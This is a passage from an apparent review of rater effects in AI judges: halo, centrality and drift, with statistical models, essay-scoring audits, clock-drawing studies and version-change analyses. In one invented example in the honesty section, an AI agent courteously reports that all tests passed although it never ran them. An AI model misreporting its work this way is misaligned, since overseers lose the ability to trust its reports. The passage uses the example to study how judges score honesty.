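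The model could also miss some halo in AI judges. A judge that always scores honesty one point below tone isn't rating the two separately, but the model can still classify it as a normal rater because its criteria differ in difficulty. Residual correlations could reveal this halo. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?*, published in April 2026, adds rating times to the approach, though again for human raters.

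### The essay audit's halo test and its reversal

Sunkavalli's audit included a pre-registered test of whether AI judges show more halo than trained people. The measure was the residual correlation. For each judge, Sunkavalli correlated the standardised residuals for every pair of competencies and averaged the results. (An early version of the analysis mixed raw and residual correlations, but a quality check caught this before the method was final.)

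On the Portuguese essays, the average for the twelve judges was .264. Individual judges ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite correlated almost equally well with the human scores (.51 and .50), so agreement with those scores did not reveal this difference.

Because the markers of the Portuguese essays are unknown, the human comparison used two sets of English essays, sets 7 and 8, in which two trained people had scored several traits. The human scorers' residual correlations were between .00 and .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, which gave a pooled baseline of .148. The test required the AI judges to exceed this baseline by more than .10. Their average exceeded it by .116, and five of the twelve judges met the requirement individually. This was weak evidence for extra halo in AI judges, because the plan did not define a pass exactly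 and the baseline averaged two very different sets.

The judges and the people had also scored different essays on different rubrics. After an independent review raised this problem, Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges score the same traits on sets 7 and 8 and fitted one model per set to the judges and both people together.

| Comparison | AI judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered: judges on Portuguese essays, people on English ones | .15 to .49 (mean .264) | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
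| Set 7, fitted together | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8, fitted together | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

This reversed the result. No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. The two people's residual correlations changed most, although their scores were the same, rising from .00–.26 in a model fitted to them alone to .36–.59 in the joint model.

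The four-step argument suggests why. A model must estimate each essay's quality from the raters' scores, so part of every rater's impression ends up in the estimate. With two raters, each contributes half. Suppose there are five criteria, and raters' impressions are independent and vary as much as the noise in a single score. If the analyst knew the true quality, each rater's residuals on different criteria would correlate at .50. With quality estimated from thirteen raters, the correlation would be .48. With two raters it would be only .29, and with one −.25, because a sole rater's residuals on an essay must sum to zero.

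The pre-registered comparison therefore made the human raters look better than they were. Their figures came from a model with two raters, while the AI judges' figures came from a model with twelve judges and the human reference scores.

But the number of raters explains only part of the change. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of zero with two raters would rise to less than .2 with thirteen, well short of the .36 and .47 on set 7. The rest may arise because eleven of the thirteen raters in the joint model are AI judges, so the estimated quality is mostly what the AI judges agree on. If both people see merit in an essay that the AI judges miss, the people's residuals are positive on every trait, and the statistic counts this as halo even if the people are right. Any halo that the AI judges share, however, becomes part of the estimated quality and isn't counted. The joint model is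 therefore likely to favour the AI judges.

Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and acknowledges that a clear failure of the first test might not have led to the second. Fitting the AI judges two at a time, as the humans-only model did with the two people, would be fairer, but this would still miss any halo that both judges in a pair share.

### Five criteria that behave like one

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports larger correlations. Four older judges, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, assessed replies to the 500 difficult queries of the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto. They compared each reply with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the judges were instructed not to mix criteria, the rank correlations were above .93 for most pairs of criteria.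 Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the five criteria together carry little more information than one.

These are raw correlations, so they include true halo, and probably a lot of it. The models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that will lose on almost any criterion, to versions of GPT-4. The safety scores need particular caution because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave no usable safety verdict in 33% of cases, and the analysis counted these as "no preference".

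A single dominant impression would not explain all the results. If it determined every judgement, the five scores should closely predict the overall verdict. They explained 74% of the variance in overall verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, and the researchers conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the failures. The ranking would also stay the same if the models differed a lot in overall ability, so a stable ranking can't show how much halo there was. The experiment also did not have judges score safety in isolation.

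### One call per criterion

Scoring the criteria together increased halo in the essay audit. Sunkavalli had the six cheapest judges rescore 125 essays with a separate call for each competency. The median residual correlation fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Sunkavalli added this test after the main study and labels it exploratory.

A likely reason is that a language model writes its scores one after another, so the first score can influence the rest. Order seems to matter for people too. Kim found less halo across a group of human raters when the criteria came in random order (*Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*). Separate calls go further than random ordering because the judge never sees its other scores. But the same striking feature can still influence all five calls, which may be why about half the correlation remained. Some of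 the drop may also be noise, because separate calls give each score its own random variation, which lowers the correlation without making any score more accurate.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges' accuracy when given one criterion per call with their accuracy when given the whole rubric. It tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 1,021 essays, answers and dialogues from nine collections with human labels. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine collections), 16 showed no difference of more than five points, 7 were inconclusive and only 4 showed a significant difference. Using the whole rubric raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on learner essays by about six points each, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies.

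Switching method changed 24% of Luna's individual verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Just repeating the whole-rubric calls on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12%, respectively.

Accuracy is a poor test for halo because halo can make scores more accurate. On the learner essays, Luna marked more than a level too low on average when it scored one criterion at a time. With the whole rubric, its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax and from 12% to 26% on vocabulary, but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. This could be because reading the criteria together pulled the scores towards each other and raised some that were too low, but we can't confirm that from the accuracy figures.

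The human labels may contain halo as well. In the collection of chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch report a correlation of .94 between people's scores for correctness and for overall helpfulness. If part of that correlation is illusory, a judge with the same halo would agree with the labels more than a judge without it.

Separate calls are still a cheap precaution. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, they required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges reason about every criterion either way.

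### A polite, fluent and dishonest answer

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent replies with a courteous, well-organised report that all the tests passed, but the transcript shows that it never ran them. The correct scores are 5 for tone, 5 for clarity and 1 for honesty. Judge A gives these scores. Judges B and C also give 5 for tone and clarity, but the report's courtesy and organisation lead them to give 4 for honesty.

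The nine scores average 4.3. If the judges are equally severe and the criteria equally difficult, a model with a single quality predicts about 4.3 for every score. Judge A's honesty score, the only correct one, is 3.3 points below that prediction, while every other score is within 0.7 points of it. An analyst who looks for unexpected scores would therefore flag the one judge that detected the lie. A separate model for honesty would not solve this, because the other two judges would still outnumber Judge A.

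A wrong honesty score can also come from missing the evidence in the transcript, as judges B and C may have done. To test for halo, an experimenter could rewrite the report in curt, clumsy prose while keeping the false claim and the stated confidence the same, since overstating confidence is itself dishonest. If the honesty score falls from 4 to 2, the polish was raising it. This test holds honesty constant, so it works even with a single judge, and even if every judge has the same halo. Honest reports need the same test, because halo could also lower the honesty score of a truthful but curt reply.

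A search found no studies that measure halo in AI judges' scores for harm, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The closest work measures judges' agreement with annotators. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to score replies for comprehension, capability, tone, honesty and harm. The judge's kappa with local annotators was a high .81, but a single kappa can't show whether a pleasant tone raises the honesty score.

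*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges on six safety criteria and finds that they disagree more on some than on others. If every judge had merged the six criteria completely, disagreement would be about the same on all of them. The finding is weak evidence against complete merging on safety rubrics, but it is consistent with a great deal of halo.

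## Centrality: scores that avoid the ends of the scale

Centrality makes a judge's scores too similar across different outputs, whereas halo makes them too similar across the criteria for one output. Judge C shows centrality in the invented example, with its harm scores of 2 and 3.

### Stretched thresholds

The basic many-facet Rasch model can't describe Judge C, because it assumes that all raters share the same thresholds. In 2018 Jin and Wang added another number for each rater, and Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, used the extended model to compare ways of detecting centrality:

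ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − ωτₖ

The only new term is ω (omega), which multiplies the thresholds. When ω is 1, the model is the same as the ordinary one. When ω is above 1, the thresholds move apart, so the middle scores cover a wider range of quality and the end scores a narrower one. When ω is below 1, the rater overuses the end scores, which Jin and Eckes call extremity.

On a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best and the thresholds are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, a very good reply (θ − β − α = 2) has a 59% chance of a 4, and a very poor reply (θ − β − α = −2) has a 59% chance of a 1. If ω is 2, the thresholds become −3, 0 and 3, and both probabilities fall to 24%. An extra logit of severity instead lowers the good reply's chance of a 4 to 30% and raises the poor reply's chance of a 1 to 81%.

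Crowding near the top of the scale needs another explanation, because a judge that gives almost everything an 8 out of 10 is lenient and also fails to separate good outputs from mediocre ones. A larger ω alone would not produce those scores.

### A harmful reply that scores 3.4

To illustrate centrality in score points, suppose a judge scores harm from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and always reports 3 + 0.4 × (true score − 3).

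| True harm score | Judge's score | After adding 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

If the developer counts an attack as successful at a score of 4 or above, the judge misses attacks whose true score is 4 or 5, even though its scores correlate perfectly with the true ones.

Suppose the developer mistakes this for leniency and adds 0.6 to every score. The cut now works, since all true 4s and 5s reach it and no lower scores do. But adding a constant doesn't change the distance between scores. If two models' replies have true averages of 1.5 and 3.5, the judge reports 2.4 and 3.2, which the correction raises to 3.0 and 3.8. The 2-point gap still appears as 0.8, and the safer model's average is now 1.5 points too high instead of 0.9.

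The developer might instead estimate the offset from a sample of replies with trusted human scores. If most of these replies are harmless and their true average is 1.5, the judge's average of 2.4 makes the judge look too harsh, so the developer subtracts 0.9 from every score. A reply with a true score of 4 then gets 2.5. This correction would make the average more accurate but push the harmful replies further below the cut.

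Reversing the formula would fully correct the scores in this example, but a real judge's scores also contain noise, and dividing by 0.4 multiplies that noise by 2.5. If the judge has to answer in whole numbers, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 all round to 3, and the differences between them can't be recovered.

The damage also depends on where the threshold is. *MHSafeEval* (2026) uses a model to score harm in counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 and treats 2 or more as harmful. The judge in the table would flag every dialogue, including the harmless ones. A threshold at the midpoint would hardly be a problem. For example, Anthropic's rubric for a model's internal states counts scores of 6 or more out of 10, so squeezing scores towards 5.5 moves none of them across the threshold.

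### Why infit misleads

Centrality, like halo, can push infit in either direction. Analysts have often taken low infit as a sign of centrality, since a rater who gives 3s to everything seems predictable. But Myford and Wolfe gave an example where centrality raises infit, in which a rater scores one person on ten traits that differ widely in difficulty. The model's expected scores are high on the easy traits and low on the hard ones, so a rater who gives the middle score for all ten is far from the expected score nearly every time, and infit rises above 1.

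Jin and Eckes tested this with 25 simulated raters whose ω ranged from 0.17 to 3.69. Each simulated performance had scores on four criteria, two easy and two hard. The table shows the average correlation between ω and each statistic as the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard criteria increased.

| Statistic | Difficulties of −1 and 1 | −1.5 and 1.5 | −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infit | −.71 | −.04 | .60 |
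| Correlation of residuals with expected scores | −.98 | −.98 | −.98 |
| Standard deviation of the rater's own thresholds | .98 | .98 | .98 |
| Standard deviation of the raw scores | −.93 | −.95 | −.96 |

Low infit indicated centrality when the criteria were fairly similar, was uninformative at the middle setting, and indicated extremity when the criteria were far apart. Across these settings, the average infit of the most central rater rose from 0.90 to 1.45. A safety rubric could easily have criteria this far apart, since almost every reply scores well on tone and far fewer do on completeness.

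The other statistics worked in all three conditions. The residual correlation detects centrality because a central rater scores good outputs lower than expected and poor ones higher, so residuals fall as expected scores rise. With the trusted panel's scores as the expected ones, Judge C's harm residuals for the first five replies are +1, +1, +1, 0 and −1, and their correlation with the panel's scores is −.94. Judge B's severity adds one point to every residual, so it doesn't produce this pattern.

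The spread of a judge's raw scores can be measured without a statistical model. Jin and Eckes warn that the spread is hard to interpret when raters have scored different work, but AI judges can all score the same outputs. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, look for compression by comparing the standard deviation of a model's scores with that of the human scores. But noise widens the spread, so an erratic judge can match the human standard deviation even if it compresses real differences.

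As with halo, these statistics miss centrality that all the judges share, unless the analyst also has scores from outside the panel.

### Clock drawings

The clearest evidence of centrality in AI judges comes from the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave four general-purpose models a written rubric and 597 drawings, about 100 at each score.

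GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings. An image-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues had trained on similar drawings did so on 91%. But of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. Of the 100 with a human score of 5, it gave 60 a score of 4.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect judge, because errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards. The trained network faced the same limits, but it erred towards the centre on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. It also recovered more of the extreme scores, so errors in the human scores can't explain all of GPT-5's shortfall. Across the whole scale, however, the slope of GPT-5's average score against the human score was only 0.05 lower than the network's. GPT-5's bias towards the centre was far milder than that of the invented judge with a slope of 0.4, and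 it was mostly at the two ends.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can give top scores but tends to withhold them. Stretched thresholds don't fully explain these numbers, though, because a judge with a high ω would still give more 5s to the better drawings. GPT-5 apparently struggled to tell the top two levels apart, and rescaling its scores couldn't fix that.

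Zhang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. Adding 30 scored examples, five for each level, raised GPT-5's accuracy on the true 5s from 22% to 52%, but on the true 0s only from 35% to 41%. The large gain on the 5s suggests that the low accuracy there was partly due to a lack of examples. The second change removed all medical language, in case it was making the models cautious about implying a diagnosis. This made the results worse, and accuracy on the true 5s fell to 5%. GPT-5 also shifted scores towards the middle of the scale on 386 drawings from a separate group of patients in Thailand.

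The other models were worse at the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues treat a score of 3 or lower as a sign of possible impairment. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3 or lower to 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 69%, though general strictness may have contributed. These errors are false alarms in dementia screening, but on a harm scale that flags scores of 4 or higher, they would be missed attacks.

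### How a noisy reference imitates centrality

Human scores contain errors, and the highest ones are more likely than average to be too high. Suppose 80% of the variance in a set of human essay scores comes from real differences in quality. Essays that the human scored 10 points above the mean are then, on average, only 8 points better than the mean, an effect called regression to the mean. A perfect judge would score these essays 8 points above the mean on average, and so would appear to compress the scale by a fifth.

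Sunkavalli's essay audit ran into this problem with the Portuguese essays, where the twelve judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper limits because each essay had only one human score. Correcting each judge's slope as well as its average level reduced the typical error only from 160 points to 154, a difference that could be due to chance.

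Two people had scored the English essays, which allowed a better test. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and then compared the judges' scores with the second person's. If the first person was too generous to an essay, the second probably wasn't, so a perfect judge would no longer seem to compress the scale.

All eleven judges still showed compression on two of the four sets after this check. The median slope of their error against essay quality was −0.72 on a scale with a range of 5 points and −3.28 on one with a range of 12. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, a set of long narratives, the median slope was +2.04 on a range of 25, so the judges exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. Because the same eleven judges scored all four sets, these results are strong evidence that centrality is not a fixed trait of a judge.

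In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three overvalued the weakest work and undervalued the strongest. Averaging their marks did not remove the error because the models shared it. The prompts gave each model the usual distribution of grades, and GPT-5.4's prompt also told it not to compress marks into a narrow middle range.

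Each assignment had only one final human mark, however, so part of this compression is probably regression to the mean. An overgenerous human mark also makes all three models look too harsh at once, which would make their errors look more shared than they are. The choice of prompts may also have contributed to the compression. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts on a separate sample and kept the one with the lowest squared error for each model. An unsure marker can reduce squared error by staying close to the average, so this method favours prompts that produce marks near the average.

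### Chief executives, job applicants and typists

Caution of this kind can be correct, but it can also persist when the instructions call for low scores. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini appraise people in three settings, starting with the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. On a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), about 60% got a 3 and almost nobody got a 1. The ratings were also lenient, with far more 4s and 5s than 1s and 2s. Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to give a 1 to anyone in the bottom fifth. Although there is no agreed measure of how well an executive performed, about 20% of them should have got a 1 under this rule. The model gave a 1 to 0.2% of them, or 0.8% when it rated five at a time.

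In the second setting, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them. Leniency was the main problem, and centrality was weaker than in the first setting. Asking the rater to give each score to a fifth of the applications, and showing it five applications at a time, almost solved the problem, with close to 20% of applications at each score.

In the third setting, people had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. The model saw a person's result on one random page, along with the 42.5% average for all workers. With labels such as "meets expectations", 56.5% of the ratings were in the middle category. When the categories were fifths instead, centrality and leniency both disappeared, even though the model rated one person at a time.

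When Rilke and Sliwka asked for a rating from 0 to 100 that reflected the person's result over all ten pages, the model's answers almost exactly followed the line 20.2 + 0.525 × the result on the one page. Someone with 90% on that page got a rating of about 67. Such ratings are close to the best possible estimates, even though they look severely compressed, because one page is a small sample and most people who get 90% on one page do worse on the others. Rilke and Sliwka found that the model's ratings were much more accurate than those of human raters with the same information.

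A best estimate can still be the wrong number for a safety test. Suppose a judge can't tell whether the instructions in a reply would work, so it assigns a 40% chance that the reply deserves a 5 for harm and a 60% chance that it deserves a 1. Its best estimate is 2.6, well below a cutoff of 4. The developer would probably want to know about the 40%, so it would be better to ask the judge how likely the reply is to deserve a 4 or higher.

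### Scores that crowd at the top

Judges' scores for chatbot replies often cluster near the top of the scale. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models score replies to 5,000 prompts, one reply at a time. Each prompt had a preferred reply and a rejected one. Some judges gave even the rejected replies an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10.

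Ties are better evidence of range restriction than high scores alone, because a rejected reply can still be good. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred reply a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1%. Girrbach and colleagues also replaced the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. This raised average accuracy on comparisons between replies by up to five percentage points, so some judges' probabilities reflected differences between replies that didn't appear in their whole-number scores.

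Crowding also varies by subject. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave nearly perfect scores to most mathematics answers, whatever their quality, and their correlation with human scores was about zero. The same models' scores for programming answers correlated with human scores at about .48.

Harm judges can also give scores near the ends of the scale. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) describes a judging prompt with a 1-to-5 scale that produced average harm scores of 4.4 for irrelevant replies and 4.7 for replies that only repeated the user's request. The likely cause is vague wording in the rubric for scores of 1 to 4. Another prompt, StrongReject, avoids the problem by telling the judge to give irrelevant replies a zero.

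These studies suggest that centrality is common in AI judges but depends on the task. It was clear for clock drawings, present on only two of the four English essay sets, and weaker than leniency for job applications. Judges fail to use the whole scale more often than they show centrality, but their scores can cluster at almost any point. The proposed explanations are untested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences passes on people's dislike of extreme ratings, while Rilke and Sliwka point to the positive tone of most writing about performance. Either could explain a general tendency, but neither explains why the same judges compress the scores for one set of essays and exaggerate the differences in another. A developer therefore has to check each judge on each rubric.

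### When severe harm is rare

This check is difficult in safety evaluations because the outputs that matter most are rare and at one end of the scale. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies deserve a 4 for harm and the rest deserve less. A judge that gives those 10 a 3 and scores the other 990 correctly agrees exactly with the trusted scores 99% of the time and is never more than a point away, but the attack success rate falls from 1% to zero.

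A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find the error, because scores at the end of the scale can be rare. Zhang and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the 63,351 clock drawings from their main source for testing, and only 97 of those had a score of 0. They could measure GPT-5's errors at the bottom of the scale only because they used all 97 and limited every other score to 100 drawings. A developer can build a similar test from replies that people have already judged severely harmful. Those replies should get a second, independent human score, since some of the first scores will be too high.

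The top of a harm scale may also need simpler categories. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found that when AI judges rated hate speech, the thresholds between answers were out of order on the most severe questions. This problem can't be described as a stretching or squeezing of the scale.

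## Drift: when the judge itself changes

A rater who marks essays for a month may mark the last one differently from the first. Tired raters get careless, practised raters become more consistent, and a run of weak essays can lower a rater's standard for a pass. In each case the rater carries something over from one essay to the next. An AI judge with fixed weights (the numbers a model learns in training) carries nothing over between separate calls. If it scores the same reply in March and again in June, with the same prompt and software, any difference between the scores is random noise.

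An AI judge can still drift in three ways. Its developer can replace it with a new version, or the company that hosts it can change it without telling anyone. If the judge scores many outputs in one prompt or conversation, the earlier outputs also become part of its input and can affect the later scores. This third way is the closest parallel to human drift.

### Earlier items in the same context

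Putting many items in one prompt saves tokens because the instructions appear only once. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether batching changes the verdicts. Five small open-weight models scored 2,000 social-media comments for harm and graded 2,000 short student answers, in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, compared with 4% to 8% for trivial changes such as rewording the instruction. For four larger models, reshuffling changed 6% to 15%. On an easier task, rating reviews from one to five stars, it changed only 3% to 4%.

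The usual accuracy checks would hardly detect the effect of batching. For the five small models, a standard measure of how well the scores separate the human-labelled classes moved by at most 0.033, because some items' scores rose while others fell. But batching also changed severity. Gemma 4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it scored them one at a time and 31% in batches. Averaging over many batches doesn't fix this, since the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the one-at-a-time verdict on 8% to 18% of decisions.

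Studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, gave three commercial judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in a single prompt each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because the proposals that remain after a strong one is accepted are slightly weaker on average. But the effect persisted for all three judges in a statistical model that controlled for proposal quality. People also tend to avoid long streaks of the same decision. The judges' overall strictness also varied between batches, with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 1.08 logits, even though every batch contained the same proposals.

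*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports the opposite. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals after a conversation in which 90% of the answers were the same. Their verdicts moved about five percentage points towards that answer, and about twice as much on items where the model was unsure. The sign of the reported average doesn't match the paper's formula, so the direction is less certain than the size. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, so the effect doesn't build up as fatigue would.

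Both results could be right. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the outcomes and the facts of earlier cases separately. It found that past approvals make another approval more likely, but past cases with strong facts make the current one look weaker. A judge that has just accepted a good proposal could therefore become more or less likely to approve the next one, depending on which effect is stronger.

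An earlier score for the same output can also influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges a randomly chosen "previous score" when they rated an answer from 0 to 5, and concludes that seeing such a score makes the judge's own score less independent. This matters when a model revises its work over several rounds and the judge's notes stay in the prompt.

The remedy for all of these effects is to score each output in a fresh context. Xie and Alanwar point out that this need not take much more computation, because the software can store the processed instructions and reuse them for every item.

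### Changes that nobody announces

Fresh contexts don't help if the model behind the service changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method requests a single token (a word or part of a word) from a hosted model every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 hosted models. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable because the weights are public. The researchers asked two providers about the changes. Both declined to give details, but one said it makes changes regularly. A change in these probabilities doesn't necessarily move a judge's scores enough to matter.

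Some unannounced changes do move scores. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate 40 US presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. For most configurations, scores drifted slowly, with ratings 25 days apart differing by about a tenth of a point more than ratings one day apart. But Vasilyev also found three abrupt changes that left little or no visible trace. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date on six days, and its ratings changed on exactly those days.

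Drift can also affect only one way of accessing a model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025, Grok 4 on its website gave a pseudoscientific claim scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, every score was between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version. The average score through the API was the same both times.

These two studies used consumer websites, which change more freely than the dated model versions that developers can request. But developers can also lose access to a judge, as happened during Sunkavalli's essay audit when the provider cut off Claude Sonnet 4. Sunkavalli noticed within hours because each judge was regularly rescoring twelve fixed essays at temperature zero to check that the model had not changed. A developer who wants to compare an old judge with its replacement has to collect the old judge's scores before access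 ends.

### Five new versions in the essay audit

The largest measured shifts come from new versions. Sunkavalli's audit included five pairs of older and newer models. The table gives their results on the Portuguese essays, in points out of 1,000. A positive change means the newer model was more lenient.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score | Gap to human average, before and after | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
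|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −101, −56 | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −56, −189 | −.128 to −.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −127, −147 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148, −23 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30, −40 | −.013 to +.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, but they went in different directions. Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one step and much stricter in the next.

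Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with human scores stays the same. The data refuted this prediction. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive.

The third column may explain why, since kappa rose when the new version's average was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away. Llama went from 30 points above the human average to 40 points below it, so its distance grew by only 10 points and its kappa hardly changed. A developer who watches only kappa could therefore miss a judge's change from too lenient to too strict. Correlation is even less useful here because it changed by no more than .03 in any pair.

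Sunkavalli used a hosted service, so these shifts could come partly from the software that runs the models and not only from new weights.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. When results change after a change of judge, the new judge may be more capable, have different biases or fail on different material, and its accuracy alone can't show which. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on sets of human judgments. Going from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one difficult set, but further increases in size brought smaller and less consistent gains. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a significant difference.

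### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what changes within the scores when a newer version of a model replaces an older one. They downloaded three pairs of open-weight models (Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2) and froze the weights so that no provider could alter them. Each model scored research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, one per call, so earlier items could not influence the scores. The full set had 348 proposals, with soundness scores and verified flaws from the conference reviewers. They set aside 48 of these as anchors, including 12 without serious flaws and 12 with known ones.

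They describe a judge with a short formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of one proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w gives each criterion's weight, and b is a constant. The function g turns the result into a score on the scale and never gives a better result a lower score. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

| What changes | Signature | Remedy |
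|---|---|---|
| Origin (b) | All scores shift the same way, and the order stays the same | Calibrate the scores |
| Order (w) | Some pairs of proposals swap places | Rescore the old outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution (g becomes nearly flat) | Most outputs get one score, but the explanations are still specific | Don't use the new judge |

The average is a poor guide, as this invented example shows. The old judge gives soundness three quarters of the weight and novelty one quarter.

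| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

The average changes most when only the origin has moved, which is the easiest change to correct, since subtracting 1 restores every old score. When the judge swaps the weights of soundness and novelty, the average stays the same, but A and B change places. A global recalibration, meaning one formula that converts every old score into a new one, can't describe this change, because A and C both had a 7 from the old judge and now have a 5 and a 7. When resolution is lost, the new judge gives all three proposals a 6, and no formula can recover the different old scores from that.

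The three real pairs differed in much the same way. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on both the anchors and the wider set of proposals. Zhang and Yang classify this as mainly a change of origin.

Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider set, where the difference could be due to chance. The average difference was small because larger shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they rated highest. Zhang and Yang read this reversal as a sign that the two versions rank proposals differently. It is weak evidence on its own, because a new version that kept the same ranking but used more of the scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong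 ones higher. The rankings are better evidence, because two runs of the same version agreed much more closely (a rank correlation of .70 or more) than the two versions agreed with each other (.51).

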